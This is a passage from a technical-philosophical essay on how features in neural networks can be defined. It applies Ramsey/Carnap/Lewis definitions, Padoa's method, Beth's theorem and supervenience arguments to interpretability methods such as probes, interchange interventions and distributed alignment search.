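The running-total network outputs x1 + x2 + x3, and S is x1 + x2. A functional definition of S might read: S is the quantity that depends only on x1 and x2 and that, added to a quantity depending only on x3, gives the output. With variables in place of the names, the specification A(F, G) has three conditions:

F depends only on x1 and x2;

G depends only on x3;

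F + G = output.

The base vocabulary consists of the three inputs, the output, addition, equality and "depends only on". The last phrase is the kind of causal term that Papineau says a specification needs. In this network it means that F keeps its value whenever only x3 changes. F and G range over quantities, which here are functions that assign a number to each state of the hidden layer. Neither "running total" nor S appears. The definition needs both variables because the output alone does not determine S. An output of 7 could come from a running total of 3 and a third input of 4, or from 5 and 2.

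This definition fails as it stands, because we can add any constant to F and subtract it from G. For example, F could be x1 + x2 + 1 and G could be x3 − 1. On the input (1, 2, 4), S should be 3, but the Ramsey constant allows every number as its value, since each is the value of some candidate. The Carnap and Lewis constants don't allow any number as their value.

We can repair the definition by adding the condition that F is zero when x1 and x2 are both zero. To see that this leaves only one candidate, rearrange F + G = x1 + x2 + x3 as

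F − (x1 + x2) = x3 − G.

The left side does not depend on x3 and the right side depends only on x3, so both sides are constant. The new condition makes that constant zero. Therefore F is x1 + x2, G is x3, and all three forms of definition now give S its usual value.

This description doesn't mention the hidden neurons h1 and h2. *Functionalism as a Species of Reduction* (2020) emphasises that Lewis distinguished three vocabularies, whereas most of the literature on reduction distinguishes only the "reduced" and the "reducing". He first divided the terms of a single theory into two sorts and defined one sort using the other. For the network, S is a term to be defined, and the terms for the inputs and output are used to define it. The activations supply a third vocabulary, in which S has the explicit definition (h1 + h2)/2. Finding that formula is a separate task from describing a role that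 only S fits.

### Bealer's line between explicit and functional definitions

All three constants use only the base vocabulary, but Bealer does not count them as explicit definitions because of what their quantifiers ("for every" and "there is") range over. In a first-order formula, quantifiers range only over objects, such as people or numbers. In a second-order formula, they can also range over properties and relations, as they do in the three constants.

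Bealer arranges ordinary explicit definitions in a hierarchy. The lowest level, type-0, consists of first-order formulas whose only non-logical terms come from O. If we apply this classification to networks, a linear probe's formula, w · h > t, is type-0, and so is (h1 + h2)/2.

The next level, type 1, contains inductive definitions, which start from some basic cases and give a rule for reaching more. Ancestry is Bealer's example:

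1. If u is a parent of v, then u is an ancestor of v.
2. If u is a parent of someone who is an ancestor of v, then u is an ancestor of v.

These clauses use the word "ancestor", so they look circular. A technique from Gottlob Frege and Richard Dedekind removes the circle by saying that x is an ancestor of y if and only if every relation that satisfies both clauses holds between x and y. In symbols:

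∀F {[∀u ∀v (Parent(u, v) → F(u, v)) & ∀u ∀v (∃w (Parent(u, w) & F(w, v)) → F(u, v))] → F(x, y)}.

Suppose Ann is Ben's parent and Ben is Cal's. Any relation that satisfies the first clause holds between Ann and Ben and between Ben and Cal. By the second clause, it also holds between Ann and Cal. Ancestry is the smallest relation that satisfies the clauses, and it contains just these three pairs.

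This formula has the form of a Carnap constant, and more than one relation satisfies its two clauses, including the relation that everyone bears to everyone. The formula still gives the right answer because the relation containing only the pairs common to all these relations also satisfies the clauses. The specification in the three-state example lacked this property, and its Carnap constant was too small.

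Higher-level definitions build on lower-level ones. Addition has an inductive definition of type 1 from zero and the successor function, which takes each number to the next. Multiplication is repeated addition, so its definition uses the definition of addition and is of type 2. In a neural network, "upstream of" has a type-1 definition because it relates to "has a connection into" as "ancestor" relates to "parent". If the network has a fixed number of layers, "upstream of" also has a first-order definition, since we can write out paths of each possible length.

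Type-1 definitions use second-order quantifiers, so using such quantifiers is not enough to make a definition functional. Bealer classes the whole hierarchy as non-functional because, of any two terms it defines, at least one has a definition that does not involve the other. Multiplication depends on addition, for instance, but not the other way round. He counts any other second-order formula that uses only O as functional. His standard examples are the three constants when the theory has at least two terms to define, because only then can the specification describe how the terms interact. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that Bealer denied that Lewis's definitions were functional, but Bealer's own text lists them among the standard examples.

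Bealer kept the functional category broad partly to make room for Hilary Putnam's version of functionalism. Putnam compared psychological states to the states of a finite automaton, a device with finitely many states whose machine table says how each input changes its state and what it then produces. A drinks machine that charges two coins is a simple example:

| State | When a coin goes in | Next state |
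|---|---|---|
| P | Nothing comes out | Q |
| Q | A drink comes out | P |

A device has this table if and only if there are two physical properties such that the device always has exactly one of them and they follow each other as the table describes. It is in state Q if there are two such properties and it now has the second. This is a Ramsey constant with two variables. "One coin already paid" describes the same state, but the table needs only words for coins, drinks and the order of events, not for payment.

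### Multiple realisation

One drinks machine might remember the first coin by holding a voltage, and another by moving a lever. Both have the same table, but no physical description of state Q in the first machine is true of the second. Philosophers call this multiple realisation, and it persuaded many functionalists that mental states have no explicit definitions in physical terms. According to Bealer, the basic insight was that an open-ended list of dissimilar physiological states could give rise to most psychological states, and that their possible effects are just as varied. A definition that listed a psychological state's physical forms would therefore never be complete, so a functional definition refers instead to whatever plays the role.

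The Stanford Encyclopedia uses the phrase differently. It says that a theory has multiple realisations when several things satisfy the same specification in the same situation, as {a, b} and {a, c} did above. This makes a definition ambiguous, whereas Putnam's kind of multiple realisation does not, because each drinks machine has just one state that plays the role of Q.

The argument has less force for neural networks than for minds. The running total is (h1 + h2)/2 in the original network and a single neuron in the rewritten one, whose hidden neurons are S and T. The functional definition covers both, but each has its own formula. Each further network with different weights may add another formula to the list, so there may be no finite list for all networks that add three numbers. For one trained network with fixed weights, however, the list has only one formula. The argument therefore counts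 against a universal formula, but a monitor needs a formula only for the model it monitors. That formula may still need several cases, because a network can carry the same information in different components on different inputs.

Bealer went on to challenge the functionalists' position itself, by arguing from Beth's theorem that functional definitions succeed only where explicit ones also exist.

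### Beliefs and goals in a network

Causal role is the natural starting point for describing some of what researchers look for in language models. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) asks researchers to find a system's propositional attitudes, such as believing a statement, desiring that it be true, or having some degree of confidence in it. If we find that the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active in a model, we still don't know whether it represents killing humans or not killing them. Even if we find the complete statement, we don't know whether the model has it as a goal or as a belief about the world. Chalmers proposes "thought logging", a running record of a system's attitudes. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then a judgement, with 80% confidence, that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that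 move.

Many philosophical theories of what a state represents use one or both of two principles, which correspond to the two halves of a causal role. A state represents whatever it correlates with upstream, according to an information principle, while a use principle makes its content depend on the behaviour it produces downstream. Chalmers observes that probes rely on information and that causal tracing, a form of activation patching, relies almost wholly on use. Some experiments combine the two. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network to play the board game Othello and used probes to read the positions of the pieces from its activations. When researchers changed the activation pattern for a black piece on square e4 into the one for a white piece, the network made moves that suited a white piece there.

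For goals, Chalmers cites the principle that a system desires something roughly when it acts in ways that would bring it about if its beliefs were true. He thinks this is plausibly part of what believing and desiring are. A specification based on this principle needs variables for both beliefs and goals, because it describes goals in terms of beliefs. Chalmers's simplest example is a thermostat that represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70. Its heater comes on because the reading is below the target, but it would also come on with a reading of 65 and a target of 75, so the heater's behaviour alone doesn't determine either value. The reading and target become distinguishable if the specification includes their causes, which are the room's temperature and the dial's position respectively.

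Chalmers's generalised attitudes do not require a mind, and even a thermostat can have them, so researchers can look for them in a language model without first deciding whether it has a mind. Existing methods are better at finding beliefs than goals. In Othello, researchers can see which pieces are on the board and use this to label the activations for training a probe. To train a similar probe for goals, they would need independent information about the network's goals, and Chalmers sees no obvious way to extend probing to goals without it.

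## When a causal role fits more than one feature

The first functional definition of the running total failed because a constant could move from one quantity to the other without changing the output. In 1900 Alessandro Padoa described a general method for exposing such failures. It works for any specification, whether of arithmetic, mental states or activations.

### Padoa's method

An interpretation, in the logician's sense, gives every term in a specification A(T, O) something to refer to. For a network, it settles which inputs, activations and outputs the base vocabulary O is about, and which function or set the feature's name T stands for. The specification implicitly defines T if any two interpretations that satisfy A and agree on O also agree on T. Bealer states this condition as an entailment, which for a single term reads:

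A(F, O) and A(G, O) together entail F = G.

We can show by Padoa's method that T has no explicit definition if we find two interpretations that satisfy A and agree on O but differ on T. Suppose A entailed that T is equivalent to some formula Q in the base vocabulary. Q contains only terms from O, so it has the same value under both interpretations. T would then also have the same value under both, which contradicts the fact that they differ on T.

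The movable constant provides such a pair. Both interpretations have the same weights, inputs, activations and output, but F is x1 + x2 in one and x1 + x2 + 1 in the other, where G is one lower to compensate. The original three conditions therefore do not implicitly define F, and F has no explicit definition relative to them.

This is consistent with the formula S = (h1 + h2)/2, because S + 1 also has a formula, (h1 + h2)/2 + 1, and the three conditions do not entail that F is S rather than S + 1. Further study of the activations would not settle the matter, since the specification does not determine which of the two F is.

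Adding the clause that F is zero when x1 and x2 are zero does fill it. The algebra behind that repair works for any network whose output is the sum of such an F and G, provided that the inputs can vary separately. The repaired specification therefore determines F in all these networks, as implicit definability requires. A single pair of interpretations is enough to refute definability, but to establish implicit definability we must rule out every such pair. (Beth's theorem concerns the further step from there to a formula.)

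Interchange interventions alone constrain a feature less than these conditions do. Suppose someone proposes S³ instead of S. In the earlier example, the swap replaced a running total of 3 with one of 8. Replacing 3³ = 27 with 8³ = 512 while holding T fixed puts the network in the same state. The same is true of any one-to-one relabelling of S, so swaps cannot determine the scale of a feature's values.

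### Values that never reach the output

A specification can also determine a feature on some inputs but not others. Suppose we change the network's output to ReLU(h1 − 10) and restrict x3 to values between 0 and 1. The last of the three conditions then becomes ReLU(F + G − 10) = output.

The clause about zero inputs no longer removes the constant. Let F be x1 + x2 + 1 when x1 + x2 is above 9 and zero otherwise, and let G be x3 − 1. These satisfy every condition, including the clause, because the input (0, 0) now lies in a region where the output is always zero. We can deal with that problem by requiring G to be x3 itself, but F is still not unique:

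| x1 + x2 | Output as x3 goes from 0 to 1 | Values of F that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 throughout | any value up to 9 |
| 9 | 0 throughout | any value up to 9 |
| 9.5 | rises from 0 to 0.5 | only 9.5 |
| 12 | rises from 2 to 3 | only 12 |

If the running total x1 + x2 is at most 9, then h1 is at most 10 and the output is zero. Any F up to 9 gives the same result, since F + x3 − 10 cannot be positive. If the running total is above 9, setting x3 to 1 makes the output positive, and the output then determines F. So F can equal the running total everywhere in one interpretation, and be zero wherever the running total is 9 or less in another. By Padoa's method, F has no explicit definition relative to this specification.

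The hidden layer hasn't changed, and (h1 + h2)/2 still gives 3 on an input such as (1, 2, 0.5). A probe would recover the exact running total from that layer, although the output depends only on whether the total is at most 9.

Swaps between permitted runs don't separate the remaining candidates, because every running total up to 9 gives an output of zero when inserted into any of those runs. A researcher could instead set T to 8, which no permitted input does. The output would then be ReLU(S − 2), so running totals of 3 and 7 would give outputs of 1 and 5. This separates most of the candidates, but only by putting the network in a state it never reaches in use.

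### Symmetries of ReLU layers

Similarly, if we swap two neurons in a hidden layer of a trained network, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the network still computes the same function. A layer of four neurons can be ordered in 24 ways without changing that function.

ReLU layers also allow rescaling, because ReLU(αz) = αReLU(z) for any positive α. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) and passes the result on with weight 6. On the input (2, 3) its activation is 4, and it contributes 24 to the next layer. If we double its incoming weights and bias and halve its outgoing weight, its activation is 8 and its contribution is still 24. A definition such as "the seventh activation is above 4" would have to change its threshold to 8, and it would need a different index if we also reordered the layer.

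In one trained network with fixed weights, a feature can be defined even if its causal role fits other features too, because the neurons are numbered and the scales are known. This is harder when the definition has to work for several networks, or when the base vocabulary leaves out the neuron numbers. For example, if two neurons in the same layer have identical incoming and outgoing weights, exchanging them leaves every weight and activation unchanged. Padoa's method then shows that no formula can pick out just one of them if the base vocabulary mentions only weights and activations.

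### Many circuits for one behaviour

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* counted the explanations that fit networks small enough to search exhaustively. Its main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1. The researchers ran every circuit (a part of the network that connects inputs to the output) on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly.

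They then read the neurons of each circuit as logic gates by deciding which of a neuron's activations count as 0 and which as 1. Several readings can fit the same neuron. Suppose its activations on the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 0, 1, 1.2 and 2. If only 2 counts as 1, the neuron is an AND gate. If everything above 0 counts as 1, it is an OR gate. If the cutoff is between 1 and 1.2, it copies the first input. They kept a reading of a circuit only if all its gates fitted together. The 85 circuits had 45,543 such readings in total, an average of 535.8 each.

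The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and looking for groups of neurons that matched their intermediate variables. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. Two of these mappings may differ in which algorithm they assign to the network, or in which neurons they match to the same algorithm's variables.

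As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of mappings from 8 to 3,700. Among the networks with at least one explanation, none had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the totals, though the reduction levelled off after four gates.

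A task with only four input patterns constrains an explanation very little, so these totals don't indicate how many explanations there would be for a language model. However, a larger network, trained in the same study to tell handwritten zeros from ones, had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. In the small networks, choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation. According to the study, anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should explain why, which is a reasonable request.

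### Alignment maps without limits

Those mappings assigned whole neurons to variables. Distributed alignment search (DAS) also allows rotations of the activations or, in some versions, more flexible maps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that if any invertible function may serve as the map, almost any algorithm for a task can be aligned with almost any network that performs it.

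A very small network shows how this is possible. It takes in two bits, a and b, and outputs a. Its hidden neurons copy the inputs, so h1 = a and h2 = b, and the output is 1 if h1 is above ½. A roundabout algorithm for the same task first computes P, which is 1 if a and b differ, and then outputs 1 if P and b differ. This algorithm also always outputs a, but the network doesn't compute P as an intermediate step.

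We can still define a map from the activations to the pair (P, b):

| Input (a, b) | New coordinates (P, b) | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |

If the base is (0, 0) and the source is (0, 1), swapping P changes the base's coordinates from (0, 0) to (1, 0). By the third row, these correspond to the activations (1, 0), and the network outputs 1. The algorithm also gives 1 when P is 1 and b is 0. Every other swap also matches the algorithm, so the network passes the interchange test perfectly for a variable it doesn't compute.

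The general proof extends this idea one layer at a time and needs five assumptions. One is that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer. The activations then identify the input, so any variable the algorithm computes from the input is also a function of the activations, even if that function is only a lookup table. The map can give this variable its own coordinate and keep the other information in an unused coordinate. This requires at least one spare neuron in each layer and enough layers to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

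A swap may then produce a combination of coordinates that no input produces. Suppose the input (1, 1) never occurs in the small network. If we swap P = 0 into the run on (0, 1), we get the coordinates (0, 1), which now correspond to no run. The algorithm's answer for this combination is 1. Since no run determines where the map sends (0, 1), we can send it to any unused activation vector that leads the network to output 1, such as (9, 5). Another assumption guarantees that each layer has activations leading to every possible output.

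The inputs must also be countable, as finite strings of text are, so that the map has only countably many points to place in a continuous space. Finally, the network must solve the task, so that runs without a swap already give the right answer. The match is perfect because we used the network's own responses to build the map.

Sutter and colleagues defend these assumptions as roughly true of real models, but acknowledge that some networks cannot produce every output. In the running-total network, the inputs (1, 2, 4) and (2, 1, 4) both give the hidden state (7, −1), but x1 + x3 is 5 for the first and 6 for the second, so no map, however complicated, can recover x1 + x3 from that layer.

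The proof only shows that a suitable map exists, so the researchers also tested whether training could find one. They repeated the hierarchical-equality experiment with a network whose three layers each had 16 neurons, comparing whole neurons, rotations and a flexible non-linear map. With rotations, accuracy fell sharply in the third layer, which would suggest that the variables are easiest to find earlier in the network. With the non-linear map, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. On untrained networks with random weights, the most complex map still exceeded 80% accuracy.

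A second experiment used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records the order of the names. The non-linear map reached 100% accuracy on randomly initialised models of every size. It also aligned the algorithm, less accurately, with the trained versions of the two smallest models, which never learned the task. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes a network that solves the task.

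The exception was an algorithm that copies the first object of the hierarchical-equality task into a variable. Its accuracy stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map. Further tests indicated that the information was present but the map was too small to extract it, so the limit was probably practical.

The result means that "some map gives this variable the right causal role" is far too weak a condition for defining a feature. Under the theorem's assumptions, any variable in any algorithm for the task meets this condition. Such a variable also has a formula of a sort, but much of the computation may take place in the formula rather than the network.

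### The triviality objection

Philosophers met a version of this problem when they asked what makes a physical system run a program. An early answer was that a system runs a program if some mapping from the system's states to the program's states makes the steps of one match the steps of the other. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, recall that Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that this makes running a program trivial. Suppose a program alternates between two states, P and Q, and a rock passes through four temperatures as the sun warms it. If we map the first and third temperatures to P and the second and fourth to Q, the rock counts as running the program.

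Chalmers replied in the 1990s that a program's state normally has several components. To run the program, a system must have a separate part for each component, and the causal relations among these parts must match those in the program, even for states the system never enters. The mapping for the rock fails because it covers only one sequence of temperatures and treats each temperature as an undivided state.

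Geiger, Harding and Icard consider Sutter and colleagues' theorem a stronger triviality argument, because causal abstraction already requires separate variables that respond correctly to interventions. The weak point of this requirement is what counts as a separate part. In the network trained on hierarchical equality, the algorithm's variables appeared only after a rotation, so the separate parts were coordinates rather than physical parts. The theorem applies to a definition of implementation that allows any change of coordinates.

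In their example for the same task, a circuit computes D1, whether the first pair matches, and D2, the final answer, which it computes directly from all four inputs. No component computes whether the second pair matches, but the second pair matches exactly when D1 and D2 agree. We can redescribe the circuit as one that compares each pair and then compares the results. This redescription makes interventions awkward. To set the first comparison to True and leave the second alone, we have to fix D1 at True and also rewire D2 so that it depends only on the second pair.

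The three philosophers are inclined to accept that this circuit really compares the second pair, though many people would deny it. They limit this to cases where we want to explain only one precisely defined behaviour, and their reason is that the redescription shows how to control the circuit in the algorithm's terms. They also see a benefit in the theorem, since it guarantees this kind of control over any suitable network. But a monitor has to report what the network is doing, and on this view a network that solves the task in one way also counts as solving it in many others.

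### Narrowing the candidates

The most direct remedy is to restrict the map. In the network that copies a, an unrestricted map can align P, but no rotation can. With (0, 0) as the base and (0, 1) as the source, the output should become 1. Swapping along a direction (w1, w2) of length one sets h1 to w1w2, which is at most ½, so the output stays 0. Swapping the entire layer also gives 0, because it reproduces the source run.

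Rotations also gave more believable results in the Pythia experiment. The largest model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000. The most complex map was almost perfectly accurate before training began and throughout it, whereas accuracy with rotations rose roughly in line with the model's own performance. Sutter and colleagues find it intuitive to treat this as evidence for linear features, but say they cannot formalise the intuition. Rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may learn part of the task. Researchers have had a similar dispute over how complex a probe should be and have not resolved it.

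A restriction to linear maps may also exclude real features. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences can store a symbol's position in the size of a vector and its identity in the direction, and no rotation can separate the two. As of 2025, however, Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained language model. Language models do place the days of the week on a circle, but a rotation can isolate the plane that contains it. Linear maps are therefore a sensible default for language models, but they do not guarantee uniqueness. The XOR study confined each variable to whole neurons, which is stricter than allowing rotations, and still found 159 mappings.

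Another remedy is to require that an alignment work on new inputs. The map in Sutter and colleagues' proof overfits in the extreme, because it is built from complete knowledge of the network's responses. A map they trained on sentences with one set of names had low accuracy on sentences with entirely different names. But their maps did generalise to new examples of the kind used in training, so an ordinary held-out test set is not enough.

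Geiger, Harding and Icard think the main reason to care which algorithm a system uses is that it helps predict what the system will do in new circumstances. If a child has learned to compare two pairs of objects and then compare the results, the child should still cope when the second pair shows arrows instead of faces. They cite work in which linear alignments helped to predict a language model's behaviour on altered versions of a task, such as a question about prices in Turkish lira instead of dollars. An alignment that exploits accidental patterns in the original inputs would probably not help with such predictions.

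In the network with the ReLU output, allowing larger values of x3 narrows the candidates for F. If x3 is at most 1, the specification leaves F undetermined wherever the running total is 9 or less. If x3 can go up to 8, F is undetermined only where the total is 2 or less, and if x3 has no upper limit, F is unique. Each extension of the input range removes candidates that disagree with the network on the new inputs, but candidates that differ only on untested inputs remain.

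Some researchers would not insist on uniqueness. If two explanations both predict a model's behaviour and allow people to control it, choosing between them may be unnecessary. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* takes this position seriously and compares it to physics, where Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics make the same predictions from different starting points. The comparison holds only if the explanations agree wherever they will be used. Two definitions of a feature may match on every tested run and disagree on the rare run that a monitor is meant to catch.

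### Naming the equivalence class

If several candidates remain, we can still state what they have in common. Joshi and colleagues urge researchers to say which equivalence class their evidence identifies and to make no claims about differences within that class. In the original specification of the running total, the class contains every function S + c. Because c cancels, the specification determines how much F differs between two runs, though not its value on either one. From (1, 2, 4) to (3, 5, 9), every candidate rises by 5.

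For the network with the ReLU output and G fixed as x3, all candidates for F give the same value of max(F, 9). This quantity has an explicit definition, max((h1 + h2)/2, 9), even though F does not. A monitor that reported max(F, 9) would give the running total wherever the specification determines that total, and 9 everywhere else.

Some methods come with a proof of which class they identify. Joshi and colleagues describe sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from pairs of examples that differ in some concepts. Under the method's assumptions, the autoencoders recover the concepts that vary, except for their order and scale. Rescaling leaves zero at zero, so we can still say whether a concept is absent, but a threshold such as 4 has no fixed meaning. If sentiment and topic always change together in the training pairs, the method cannot separate them, and the candidates include mixtures of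 the two.

Whole algorithms can also form equivalence classes. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) treat two algorithms as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To compare two models, they make variants of each by altering components that don't affect the behaviour under study. They then check whether a model's activations resemble those of its own variants more closely than the other model's activations do. If neither model is consistently closer to the variants, the score is near 1 and the models probably share an algorithm.

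Sun and Toneva tested this on networks that decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. Networks with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 with one another, but only 0.01 with the counting networks. On the task with Juana and Kristi, the average score between GPT-2 and Pythia models was 0.13, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This fits earlier findings that the families use different circuits. Two pairs of models from different families scored unexpectedly high, and Sun and Toneva could only guess at the reason.

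Their measure of resemblance is linear, so it depends on the same restriction as DAS with rotations. It can also place two models in the same class even when nobody knows which algorithm they share. That would let researchers study a small model instead of a large one, but they would still have to find a formula for any particular feature.

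## Beth's theorem and the argument that functional definitions become explicit

By Padoa's method, a feature has no explicit definition if its specification fits two different candidates. In 1953 Evert Beth proved the converse for first-order logic, which is that if the specification never fits more than one candidate, some formula in the base vocabulary defines the feature. Bealer used this theorem to argue that if functionalists have the functional definitions they want, they also have the explicit definitions they reject.

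### The theorem

First-order logic builds sentences from "and", "or", "not", "every object" and "some object", plus names, predicates, relations and functions. A theory is a set of these sentences, and a model of the theory is a structure in which all of them are true. Here the theory is the causal specification A(T, O) and anything else we assume about the network.

The logician Johan van Benthem (2025), in *Definability and Interpolation in Philosophy*, gives a precise statement, which in our notation runs as follows. Suppose that A is first-order, and that any two models of A with the same objects and the same interpretation of O also agree on T. Then there is a first-order formula D(x), whose only non-logical terms come from O, such that A proves

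∀x (T(x) ↔ D(x)).

The same D works in every model of A. If T is a quantity rather than a property, we can treat it as the relation that holds between a state and a number when the number is T's value in that state. The theorem then applies as before.

The theorem is harder to prove than its converse because uniqueness is a fact about all the models of a theory and doesn't indicate what the defining formula might look like.

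### From uniqueness to a formula

The usual proof relies on William Craig's interpolation theorem. If a statement B implies a statement C, then there is a statement D, called an interpolant, such that B implies D, D implies C, and every non-logical term in D occurs in both B and C. For example, let B be "every neuron in layer 2 is active, and n is in layer 2", and let C be "if every active neuron is in the log, then n is in the log". B implies C, and "n is active" is an interpolant. It leaves out layer 2, which occurs only in B, and the log, which occurs only in C.

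Bealer sets out the proof of Beth's theorem in a note. We take a second copy of the specification in which a new name, T′, replaces T, and let c name an arbitrary object. Since the specification leaves only one candidate, A(T, O) and A(T′, O) together imply that if T(c), then T′(c). If A has infinitely many axioms, we also need compactness, the principle that whatever follows from infinitely many first-order sentences already follows from finitely many of them. We can then join the axioms we need into one sentence and rearrange the implication:

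A(T, O) & T(c) implies A(T′, O) → T′(c).

T occurs only on the left and T′ only on the right, so Craig's theorem gives an interpolant D(c) that contains neither. The left side implies D(c), so A proves T(c) → D(c). D(c) implies the right side. T′ was only a new name, so we can change it back to T, and A also proves D(c) → T(c). T and D therefore hold of the same objects.

### A definition computed from a specification

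A case in propositional logic, where each letter stands for a whole statement, is small enough to work out in full. Let r mean that a network refuses a request, and q that its keyword filter has fired. The specification of a feature T has two conditions:

r ↔ (T or q)

not (T and q)

The network refuses exactly when T is present or the filter has fired, and the two never occur together. Together, these conditions determine whether T is present for each permitted combination of refusal and filter state, although neither is a definition of T.

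To find an interpolant, we check when the specification allows T to be true. If T is true, the conditions require r to be true and q to be false, so the interpolant must be true in that case. If T is false, they require r and q to have the same value, so the interpolant must be false whenever they do. Two formulas meet both requirements:

| r | q | T, by the specification | r and not q | exactly one of r and q |
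|---|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | false | false | false |
| true | false | true | true | true |
| true | true | false | false | false |
| false | true | no value fits | false | true |

Either formula defines T. They differ only in the last row, where the filter has fired but the network has not refused, and the specification rules out that case. If an intervention forced the network into that state, the two definitions would disagree, and the specification would not determine which was right.

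These formulas are the Ramsey and Carnap constants for T. "There is an F that fits, and F holds" normally quantifies over properties, but here F can only be true or false, so we can write out both cases and remove the quantifier. We can't do this with predicates, because F ranges over every set of objects. In that case, the interpolant is a first-order formula that holds wherever the Ramsey constant does and only where the Carnap constant does. If exactly one candidate fits the specification, the interpolant and both constants coincide.

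### Bealer's argument

The functionalists whom Bealer criticises hold that mental terms have no explicit definitions in a certain vocabulary, whether behavioural or physiological, but do have functional definitions in that same vocabulary. His argument against this combination has four premises:

1. A functional definition Q of T is adequate only if the theory A proves that T and Q hold of the same things.
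2. If A proves this, then the interpretation of O leaves only one candidate for T, because Q contains only terms from O.
3. If A is first-order and leaves only one candidate in every model, then A also proves that T is equivalent to a first-order formula in O. This is Beth's theorem.
4. A first-order formula in O is an explicit definition.

It follows that T has an adequate functional definition only if it also has an explicit one. Conversely, if A proves an explicit definition of T, only one candidate fits, and the Ramsey, Carnap and Lewis constants are all adequate. Bealer concludes that these methods succeed for exactly those first-order theories where they are unnecessary. He adds that they are also superfluous in practice, since people usually show that a theory fixes a term uniquely by producing an explicit definition of it.

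None of this shows that explicit definitions of mental terms exist. If the functionalists' arguments against them are sound, the functional definitions fail too. Bealer tentatively suggests that definitions might exist only relative to theories that nobody could construct and justify. One such theory would list the basic beliefs and desires of every conscious creature, past and future, and describe how each creature derives the rest.

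A functionalist who never denied that explicit definitions exist can accept the whole argument. *Functionalism as a Species of Reduction* takes this position, following Lewis, and welcomes theorems that establish a reduction of the concepts it discusses, which come from the geometry of space and time.

### The argument applied to features

Bealer wrote about minds, not neural networks. To apply his argument to a feature, we can let the objects be numbers and runs of a network. The theory then consists of the causal specification and our assumptions about how the network computes. The base vocabulary might contain the inputs and output, the activations, or both, together with arithmetic and order.

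The repaired specification of the running total fits this pattern. F depends only on x1 and x2, G depends only on x3, F + G is the output, and F is zero when x1 and x2 are. "Depends only on" is a first-order condition, since it means that any two runs with the same x1 and x2 have the same F. We already know that these conditions leave one candidate, so there should be an explicit definition in terms of the inputs and output, and it is easy to find. Write out(a, b, c) for the output on the input (a, b, c). Setting x3 to zero gives

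out(x1, x2, 0) = F(x1, x2) + G(0).

On the input (0, 0, 0), F is zero, so G(0) is out(0, 0, 0). Therefore

F(x1, x2) = out(x1, x2, 0) − out(0, 0, 0).

For example, to find the running total for the input (1, 2, 4), we run the network on (1, 2, 0), which gives 3, and on (0, 0, 0), which gives 0, and conclude that the running total is 3. This definition holds in every network that meets the conditions, whether the running total lies along a diagonal or in one neuron. Multiple realisation therefore doesn't prevent a general explicit definition here. But the definition describes the network's behaviour, not the location of the running total. A monitor that used it would have to run the network again with a different input.

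If the base vocabulary contains only activations and arithmetic, whether Beth's theorem applies depends on which networks the theory covers. In the original network, the hidden state (7, −1) represents a running total of 3. In the rewritten network, whose first hidden neuron is the running total, the same activations represent a total of 7. A theory that covers both networks therefore has two models with the same activations but different running totals, so Beth's theorem does not apply. If we add the original network's weights to the theory, the running total can only be (h1 + h2)/2.

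The weights of a trained network completely describe how it computes, and anyone with access to them can write that description down. Bealer thought nobody could have such a description of a mind. Uniqueness is still not guaranteed, because the causal specification may be loose. Proving anything about a network with billions of weights may also be impractical.

### Supervenience

Most philosophical discussion of Beth's theorem concerns supervenience. Mental properties supervene on physical ones if there can be no mental difference without a physical difference. Many physicalists accepted that mental properties supervene on physical ones but denied that physical terms could define mental ones. But if we compare whole models of a theory, supervenience is the same as implicit definability, which implies explicit definability by Beth's theorem. In an abstract for a 2023 talk at the University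 of Connecticut, Owain Griffin lists earlier discussions of the problem by Hellman and Thompson (1975), Block (1980) and Tennant (1985), and credits Hans Halvorson with reviving and refining the argument in 2019.

Bas van Fraassen (2020), in *Supervenience, Logic, and Empirical Content*, defends Halvorson's conclusion and extends it to supervenience between entire vocabularies. He groups permitted situations together when every physical sentence has the same truth value in each. If the mental supervenes on the physical, a mental claim is either true throughout a group or false throughout it, so the claim is equivalent to a disjunction of complete physical descriptions, one for each group in which it is true. The disjunction may be infinite, and perhaps no language that people use can express it. Van Fraassen describes this as a reduction that humans could not grasp. But he thinks physicalists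 gain nothing by retreating to it, because nobody could refute a supervenience thesis that can never be stated in detail.

If the permitted situations are exactly the models of a first-order theory, compactness lets us replace the infinite disjunction with a finite one. Each complete description, together with the theory, implies the mental claim. By compactness, a finite part of the description is enough, and we can write that part as one sentence. Together, these sentences cover every model in which the claim is true. If no finite number of them did, then by compactness there would be a model in which the claim was true and all of the sentences were false, which is a contradiction. Some finite disjunction of the sentences is therefore equivalent to the claim.

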